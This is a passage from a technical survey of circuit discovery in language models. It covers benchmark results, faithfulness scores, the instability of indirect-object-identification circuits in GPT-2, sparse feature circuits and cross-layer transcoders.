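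Patching every edge doesn't always give the best results, which is surprising because EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues had to run edge patching on fewer examples because it takes more compute. Like EAP, it also tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Node methods do badly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges as part of the circuit, so their circuits can't be as small.

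EAP's scores also depend heavily on the test's ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP was about ten times further from the model with mean ablation than with corrupted prompts, probably because the benchmark also ablates with corrupted prompts. Mean ablation did better on the synthetic model, though, whose circuit is known. Real patching did worse than chance on the synthetic model but had the best CMD on GPT-2 small. Good results on a synthetic model are therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a trained one.

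### What won the 2025 shared task

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a competition. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined methods on the theory that each favours different parts of the model. Their best entry averaged four scores for every edge, from EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores. On the private test set, this raised the average CPR from 1.59, for EAP-IG alone, to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. The gain was measured on only three pairs of model and task. Since CPR was already well above 1, the earlier circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The new circuits favour it more strongly still, and they are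 no closer to the full model's behaviour.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in their own *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how to choose edges from them. When they recomputed the scores on ten samples of the IOI data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign, so an edge that seemed to help on one sample seemed to hurt on another. Their fixes were:

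- **Filtering.** Resample the training data ten times, compute a confidence interval for each edge's average score, and drop edges whose interval isn't clearly on one side of a threshold.
- **A quota.** Fill a set share of the circuit with the highest positive scores, then choose the rest by absolute size.
- **Exact selection.** The usual method works backward from the output and adds the best edge available at each step. They instead used integer linear programming to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

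On the public test sets, their chosen combinations beat the usual selection on four of six pairs for each score, mostly by small margins. The largest gain was in CPR for IOI in Qwen, from 2.27 to 2.51. In Gemma, both scores for IOI got worse. Exact selection found circuits with much higher total scores than the usual method, but they were hardly more faithful, which suggests that the edge scores are the main limitation. On the private set, an entry that combined all three fixes had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG over inputs.

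Brunello and colleagues' path method was among the best on IOI in GPT-2 small but had a CMD of 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. They suspect it searched too few paths in the deeper model. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the score. They didn't compare how much compute each entry used. Many of the gaps in CMD are 0.01 or 0.02, and the multiple-choice test sets have only 50 questions each, so small differences in rank mean little.

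### New entries and new scores in 2026

Later methods have been tested on the same benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ran RelP on Llama-3.1 and, compared with the benchmark's original results, got the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) criticise the scores themselves. Both integrate over circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with 1% to 2% of the components count as much as those with 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour. Half of each MIB score comes from circuits with at least half the edges, which explain very little. In one comparison, on subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, both CPR and CMD were better for a method that recovered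 the behaviour only at larger circuit sizes and then overshot it than for one that recovered it at smaller sizes. Their "circuit recognition score" measures the area on a logarithmic scale of size, which gives small circuits more weight.

Faithfulness also doesn't show whether the model needs the circuit. The kill score tests this by measuring the share of task performance lost when the circuit itself is patched. The net score is kill minus the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks, so a circuit made of general-purpose heads scores badly.

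The search method JuntaLearner learns which sets of heads do the most damage when patched together, while holding some later heads fixed so that they can't compensate. On MIB's public test set, it beat the circuits released with another 2026 method, MAttr, on kill, net and CMD. Its lead on CMD is better evidence than its lead on kill, which is partly expected because JuntaLearner trains for this kind of damage.

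#### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They judged each circuit by how often it gave the model's own answer on 100 new prompts, including the model's mistakes. For the greater-than task, they instead measured how often the circuit's answer was a valid later year. A pair was misranked if the faithfulness score, KL divergence on 100 other prompts, favoured the circuit with the worse record. Among circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-level version of subnetwork probing on four tasks in trained language models, this happened in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

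Some misranking is inevitable when two measures differ. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a small change in probabilities can flip a nearly tied answer, while a large change elsewhere may flip none. With 100 prompts in each set, chance will also reorder circuits that are almost equally good. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. With resampling, the misranked circuits in the four trained-model tasks were worse by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average.

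Other ablations distorted the rankings far more than resampling did. On greater-than, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, and the favoured circuit agreed with the correct answers about 26 percentage points less often than its rival. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the altered inputs a circuit receives when everything outside it is replaced, because a circuit can score well by coping with those inputs. When they restored some of the model's original signals in 100 misranked pairs, the ranking reversed in 96. Because they selected both the pairs and the signals, this shows that altered inputs can cause misranking, but not how often they do. The comparison also used resampling to decide which circuit was better, which favours scores that use resampling.

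## How far the circuit depends on the prompts and the run

A researcher who changes the prompts, or repeats the search on a new sample of similar ones, often gets a different set of edges. Yet papers refer to "the IOI circuit" as though GPT-2 small had only one, and benchmarks rank search methods on a fixed set of prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as non-unique when two different circuits both perform nearly as well as the full model, and strongly non-unique when the two also share few edges.

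Most of the studies below measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, the index is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are shared.

### Prompts on which the published algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues' three-step procedure gives no answer when both names are repeated, but the full model usually chose the right name when they tested it on such prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the published circuit on prompts of this kind. One type of prompt puts "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives something away, so both names appear twice. Another also adds "Mary sat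 on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. The table gives the average logit difference over 200 prompts of each type.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model performs worse on the new prompts, but the circuit performs almost as well as before. On the last type of prompt, the circuit favours the correct name far more strongly than the model does, so it no longer describes the model's behaviour.

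Nainani and colleagues trace this to the test and call the effect "S2 hacking" (S2 is the second mention of the subject, "John"). The published circuit has edges from the second "John" into the duplicate token heads, but none from a second "Mary", because ordinary IOI prompts don't contain one. The test averages out everything outside the circuit, which removes the information that "Mary" repeats and leaves only "John" to be suppressed as a repeated name. The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

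To find out how the model handles these prompts, Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new head had a comparable effect. They then restored the missing edges from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous-token heads, which added 10 edges to the published 110 and brought the circuit to 77% of the model's logit difference. For prompts with three mentions, they added 20 edges and reached 78%. Both circuits kept all 26 heads. Some of this overlap is automatic, since they built the new circuits by adding to the old one, but the repeated patching is independent evidence that the main heads do the same jobs.

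It is less clear what determines which repeated name the model suppresses. Two S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why it usually gets the answer right. The model also does better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2 determines which name is suppressed, because it attends much more strongly to whichever name comes first. This explanation is incomplete at best, because if 2.2 marks "Mary" more strongly, the later heads should suppress "Mary" more, which would make these prompts harder.

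### A circuit for each prompt

Most methods average over many prompts, which can hide differences between the prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt using ACC++, a method that needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

The method starts from the singular value decomposition that Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also applied to QK matrices, with query directions $p_k$, key directions $q_k$ and strengths $\sigma_k$. The residual stream at the query position is itself a sum of the outputs $o_m$ of earlier components. Combining the two sums gives

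$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m}\sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(o_m^\top p_k)(q_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term is a candidate signal, meaning what one earlier component writes along one direction that the head reads. The tracing then works backward:

1. Start with the heads that write directly toward the right answer, and take the positions they attend to.
2. For one head and one position, estimate how much each candidate signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, using integrated gradients.
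3. Remove the strongest candidate and recompute the weight. Continue until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's edges.
4. Do the same on the key side.
5. Repeat for every head that wrote one of these signals, until no heads remain to trace.

It matters that the method uses the attention weight after the softmax, because a signal that raises every score equally doesn't change the weights. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and three signals make up the scores. Signal A adds 2 to the score for "Mary", B adds 3 to both scores, and C subtracts 1 from the score for "John". The totals are 5 and 2, which gives "Mary" a weight of 0.95. Removing A lowers the weight to 0.73, and removing C as well lowers it to 0.5. B adds the most to the scores, but removing B alone would keep the weight at 0.95, so the method leaves it out.

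The test in step 3 shows what causes a head to attend where it does, but not what causes the model's answer. Franco and colleagues separately ablated some of the signals on IOI prompts and often found a measurable effect on performance. The method stops at MLPs, so it doesn't explain why an MLP wrote a signal. The threshold comes from a rule of thumb.

#### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

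Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts in both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 templates, then grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear subgroups by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the templates.

In GPT-2 small, ABBA and BABA prompts share many signals, but the summed signals into the query of name mover 9.9 at "to" point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). A language model labelled the signals from examples of text where they were strong. In BABA prompts, where the right name comes second, four heads mark that name with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 attends to the name because of this signal. In ABBA prompts the labels are vaguer and refer to repeated or parallel structure.

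Franco and colleagues conclude that the model identifies the right name by two different mechanisms. The opposed signals don't establish this, because a single mechanism that writes a positive value for one position and a negative value for the other would also produce them. Wang and colleagues had already shown that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a position signal, and that reversing it reverses the model's preference. The better evidence for two mechanisms is that the "second item" signal appears only in the BABA trace. That evidence depends on the signals' labels, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, had a label that passed their statistical test.

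They also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so the model reused components across languages but sent partly different signals between those components.

#### Circuits for templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found similar splits with a gradient-based search. They extracted one circuit per prompt for subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the circuits depended on the template in every case. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and hardly any between circuits in different groups.

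Since a task can have any number of templates, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. This matters for controlling a model by editing a circuit. In one of their examples, a patch meant to make plural verbs more likely made singular ones more likely on a different prompt. They also tried models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping these would use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in the sparser models, but for one of the two tasks, the overlap with circuits for other tasks rose by about as much. The extra overlap may therefore only mean that each part of a sparse model has more functions.

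Low overlap between two circuits would matter less if each worked on the other's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this for IOI in GPT-2, using EAP and keeping 5% of the edges. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the model, the ABBA circuit scored −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit scored −0.25 on ABBA prompts and 0.12 on BABA prompts. Neither circuit works on its own prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether they are interchangeable.

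### Repeating the search on similar prompts

Circuits differ systematically between templates, but they also change when a researcher draws new prompts from the same templates. To find the source of this variation, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, on IOI and greater-than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to the existing variation between prompts.

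An edge's average score can be reliable even when the score varies widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But many edges near the cutoff have nearly equal scores, so even a small error can change which ones enter the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues ran the circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 shared edges. The average was 0.79 for entirely new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. One likely reason resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did is that resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts each time and repeats others, so each search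 has less information. The averages also cover different tasks, because there were no paraphrases for subject-verb agreement.

The settings of the search mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the method combined scores and what it used as replacement activations lowered the overlap on greater-than to 0.09. The overlap figures for IOI are harder to use because those circuits failed under every setting, with only 3 to 12 edges and disagreement with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

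A better estimate reduces some of the instability. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by an average gradient. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x_k}\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 4 during the second, and the gradients at those steps are 3 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. The new method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

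### Different edges, same computation

None of this shows whether circuits with different edges compute different things. Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task that a model can solve in few ways. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

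The circuits looked somewhat specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (the Jaccard index was 0.013 to 0.032 higher), and larger models had a smaller share of edges common to all five conditions. A researcher could easily conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

Most of the functional evidence suggests that edges found for only one band are not specific to that band. When Makou and colleagues added these edges to the ones common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions improved by 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. Between 87% and 93% of the band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three runs, so they were mostly products of a particular search. The common edges alone were not enough, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding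 every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in models above 70 million parameters.

When activations were swapped between two prompts at the position where the model answers, the output of the four larger models followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not both prompts came from the same band.

#### Would the tests detect a real difference?

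Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect specialisation, since finding none would otherwise mean little. They trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. After one cue word, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a table memorised in training. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads in the layers after the first, and the memorised rule on the MLPs in those layers.

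The same search and tests separated the two mechanisms in all six models. Repeated circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the result on word frequency much more convincing, although a mechanism built into a small model may be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training.

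A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found that circuits worked well across word-frequency bands. The experiments on both tasks used Pythia models and varied only how common the words were, so the results don't contradict Franco and colleagues, who changed the sentence structure. ACDC also gives each edge one score for all token positions, so the study could miss cases where bands use the same edge at different positions.

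#### Scoring by node or by edge

Makou and colleagues found that source-level scoring, a common way of scoring circuits, hides how incomplete they are. It keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if any one of them is in the circuit, whereas edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the search selected.

Edge-level and source-level scoring can give very different results. Head 2.2 in GPT-2 small has 335 outgoing edges when the query, key and value inputs of later heads count separately. If a search selects one of them, source-level scoring preserves the other 334 as well. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% with edge-level scoring and about 97% with source-level scoring. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 percentage points. Two circuits with different edges but many of the same nodes can therefore look almost identical, and almost perfect,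 under source-level scoring. Wang and colleagues' original test of the IOI circuit ablated nodes, so it has the same weakness.

### How many explanations can pass in principle

In a large model, a researcher can't rule out that a better search would find a single best circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using networks small enough to check every circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and tested every subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network.

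Eighty-five subnetworks computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 536 interpretations, which are ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron consistent with its activations. Some of these interpretations describe different algorithms. For example, "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" give the same answers through different intermediate steps. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues searched for places in the network that matched their intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

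The number of explanations rose steeply with layer width, from a median of 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. It fell as the network had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four. A language model learns far more than four tasks, so its circuits may be less ambiguous, but nobody can enumerate their explanations in the same way.

The count of 85 overstates the ambiguity in one respect, because adding a harmless edge to a working circuit gives another working circuit. Choosing the smallest would remove many of these, but Méloux and colleagues report that this didn't leave a single explanation in their networks. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Having several that work equally well may be acceptable for predicting or controlling a model, but not for learning which algorithm it runs.

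Finding the best circuit may also be impractical even where one exists. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this problem in *The computational complexity of circuit discovery for inner interpretability*, which Méloux and colleagues cite as a sign that interpretability may have fundamental limits. Hardness results of this kind usually concern the worst case, so a search can still find a good circuit in a particular model, but without a guarantee that no better one exists.

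#### IOI with two heads

A smaller circuit than the one in GPT-2 small can solve a symbolic version of the IOI task. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models from scratch on symbols instead of English sentences. A model with one layer, two attention heads and no MLPs solved the task perfectly, with one head playing an additive role and the other a contrastive one. A model with two layers of one head each did about as well by passing information between layers, mainly through queries and keys.

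So even a task this simple has at least two small solutions, and a researcher can't predict the mechanism from the task alone. GPT-2 small had to learn IOI along with everything else in its training text, using heads that also do other work. The 26 heads in its IOI circuit may reflect these conditions more than what the task requires.

### A flawed search, a redundant model or the wrong question

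Some of the variation comes from the search. Better gradient estimates make circuits more stable, and edges that appear in only one run tend to have scores near the cutoff. Larger samples and repeated runs should reduce this part, but they can't remove all the variation, because Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in toy networks when they checked every possible circuit, without sampling or approximation.

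Real redundancy would mean that the model has several routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own. The backup name movers show that GPT-2 small can produce the right name without its usual heads, but not that several complete circuits operate side by side on an ordinary prompt. Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with this kind of redundancy but don't demonstrate it. A direct test would ablate the alternative circuits separately and then together. If they are separate routes, the behaviour should survive each single ablation but fail under the joint one. The result may depend on the type of ablation, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

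Tasks defined by people may also be the wrong unit to study. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would help predict when an edit to a circuit will carry over to new prompts. But it makes "each task has one circuit" true by definition, and researchers would still have to decide how much overlap counts as the same circuit.

The IOI circuit looks more stable when described more coarsely. The main heads kept their roles when Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts, and Tigges and colleagues found the same classes of heads through training and across model sizes. The edges and signals are much less stable. So it is reasonable to speak of "the IOI heads" in GPT-2 small, but any one list of edges is best treated as a sample from many that would score about as well. Even the coarser description can hide differences, such as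 the change in what head 9.9 receives.

### Checks to run

These checks would catch most of the problems above, and several take little extra compute with a gradient-based search.

1. Repeat the search on resampled prompts and report the average Jaccard index. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 resamples and an index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. With a slow method such as ACDC, which took Makou and colleagues roughly ten GPU-hours per circuit, run it at least three times and keep the edges that most runs select.
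2. Search each template and name order separately before averaging. Then test every circuit on every other group's prompts, after confirming that it works on its own.
3. Score the circuit at the level of edges, and treat a source-level score as an upper limit.
4. Change the replacement activations and the search settings, and report which edges survive.
5. Write prompts on which the proposed algorithm should fail, and run both the model and the circuit on them. A circuit that does much better than the model probably benefits from the ablation, as the IOI circuit did when both names repeated.
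6. Before claiming that two groups of prompts use the same mechanism, run the same tests on a case where the mechanisms are known to differ.
7. Report the raw gap between circuit and model on individual prompts as well as the percentage. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that the most extreme percentages came from prompts on which the model itself barely reacted to the change from corrupted to clean.

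## Tracing circuits through learned features

Heads and MLPs are convenient nodes because they are separate parts of the architecture. But most of them do several jobs, as head 9.9 does in the IOI and acronym circuits, and each MLP node combines thousands of neurons. Splitting an MLP into neurons only partly helps, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. If so, concepts correspond to directions in activation space that rarely line up with single neurons.

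### Sparse feature circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each learned feature is a fixed direction $v_i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active that feature is on this input. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the features do not reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, so only a few features are active on any token. To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active and check which output tokens it promotes.

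In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every attention output, MLP output and residual stream vector of Pythia-70M, with 64 features for each dimension of the activation. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Because an SAE's reconstruction plus its error equals the activation $x$ exactly, the researchers could substitute this sum for $x$ inside the model without changing any output. They could then patch each feature and each error, at each token position, as a node.

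The search resembles EAP-IG. It takes a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Integrated gradients estimate how much each node matters, and the researchers keep the nodes above a threshold. An edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ gets the score

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

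where $m$ is the model's score. Suppose that feature $u$ has activation 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the other, that each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and that each unit of $d$ adds 0.8 to the score. The edge is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.8. A residual stream feature can affect one in the next layer directly or through that layer's attention and MLP, so for these edges the method subtracts the indirect part to avoid counting it twice.

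Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, including sentences with a clause between subject and verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the features much easier to interpret than neurons. But some of the nodes are error terms, which are whole vectors that nobody can interpret, and deleting the residual stream errors badly damaged the model's performance.

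The circuit that they interpreted by hand was less complete, with a faithfulness of only 0.21, because they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause that follows the subject and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause. A head-level circuit could show that a head moves information between these positions, but the features also show what the information is.

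The advantage over neurons may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The results may disagree partly because the two studies define neurons differently. Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of an activation as a neuron, even where no nonlinear function acts on it, while the later study used the neurons inside MLPs. Those neurons come with the model, whereas SAEs must be trained before tracing can begin, which takes a lot of compute.

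#### Removing a cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to change what a classifier relies on. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was male and every nurse female. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. Most methods for removing such a cue need extra labeled examples in which gender and profession come apart. Their method, called SHIFT, doesn't:

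1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's answers. Here it had 67 features.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 irrelevant, most of them apparently because they tracked gender.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier's answers carry no information about gender, and the worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

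| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the fourth row, the researchers gave neurons an unfair advantage by using balanced data to pick the ones most responsible for detecting gender, but neurons still did much worse. This is good evidence that the features separate gender from profession more cleanly than individual neurons do. It is weaker evidence that SHIFT finds unexpected cues, because the researchers had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for.

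They also ran the search on thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm found in ordinary text. Some clusters that looked like one behaviour combined several mechanisms. For example, when Pythia-70M continues a numbered list such as "A3 … A" with "4", some features handle succession in general, and others recognise only the pattern "A3 … A".

### Indirect object identification seen through features

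The clearest addition to the IOI account comes from Kissane and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs to show that the position signal mostly records whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". Their result corrected the account of what information the heads pass to each other but left the heads' roles unchanged.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) studied when GPT-2 small fails at IOI. They ran the model on 300 prompts and compared the activity of 24,576 SAE features just before layer 8 on failed and successful prompts. The model succeeded on 79.7% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues found a success rate of 99.3%, but they checked only whether the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any word other than the right name as a failure.

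The feature that best separated failures from successes was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". It was about 56 times as active on failed prompts because of the object in the sentence. When the prompt mentioned "the keys", the model failed 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the other seven objects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that the model confused house keys with encryption keys and that this interfered with the name circuit.

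Three checks undermined that explanation:

- Deleting the feature did not help. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
- A simple classifier on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one that used the top 100 features (0.929 and 0.927, where 0.5 is chance).
- With five different random samples of prompts, the failure rate on "keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but this feature ranked first in only one sample.

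The deletion test can't rule the feature out completely, because at least nine other features separated failures almost as well, and some of them probably also respond to "keys". The audit also averaged activity over the last three tokens, which include "keys" in a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", so the feature may only respond to the presence of that word. The feature therefore adds a fact about behaviour to the head-level account. The objects in IOI templates, which the circuit treats as interchangeable, can decide whether the model gives the right answer. Nobody has traced why, and the feature does not explain it.

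#### Decomposing the weights

Both studies break up activations. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, break up the weight matrices too. They approximate what a matrix $W$ does to the input $x_t$ at token $t$ as a sum of simple components:

$$W x_t \approx \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c$$

Component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. The gate $g_{t,c}$ is 1 if the component is in use at that token and 0 otherwise. Many different sums could approximate the same matrix, so the method ties each component to an activation feature and opens the gate only when that feature is active. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi had also split heads into directions, but their method required the directions to be at right angles, which limits their number. The new method used 24,576 components for one matrix in GPT-2 small.

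Cao and colleagues applied their method to the IOI heads and found a duplicate-name component in head 3.0 and an induction component in head 5.5, both of which feed the part of head 8.6 that performs S-inhibition. They had not used any labels from the published circuit in training. The roles and links agree with those Wang and colleagues found, so the result supports the earlier account and narrows each role from a whole head to a part of its weights. Since Cao and colleagues knew which heads to examine, the experiment is a better test of the method than of the circuit.

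### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Tracing a path from feature to feature is hardest at the MLPs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. They instead trained a transcoder, a wide, sparse network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so its direct effect on a later feature is its activation times a fixed number.

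Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell) \qquad\qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

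JumpReLU passes a value through if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which shortens the paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven features that all meant "Copenhagen", and the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. However, the original model may build up the signal layer by layer, in which case the shorter path misdescribes it.

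Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, it agreed with an 18-layer model's top prediction on half of a set of test prompts, chosen so that the original model was right but not very confident. That is too inaccurate to study directly, so for each prompt they construct a local replacement model:

1. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features.
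2. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.
3. Fix the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at the values they had in the original run.

On that prompt, the local replacement model matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence for the explanation because the error terms guarantee the match. The local replacement model is useful because the input to every feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph shows these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate outputs, and each edge's value is the source's activation times its weight to the target.

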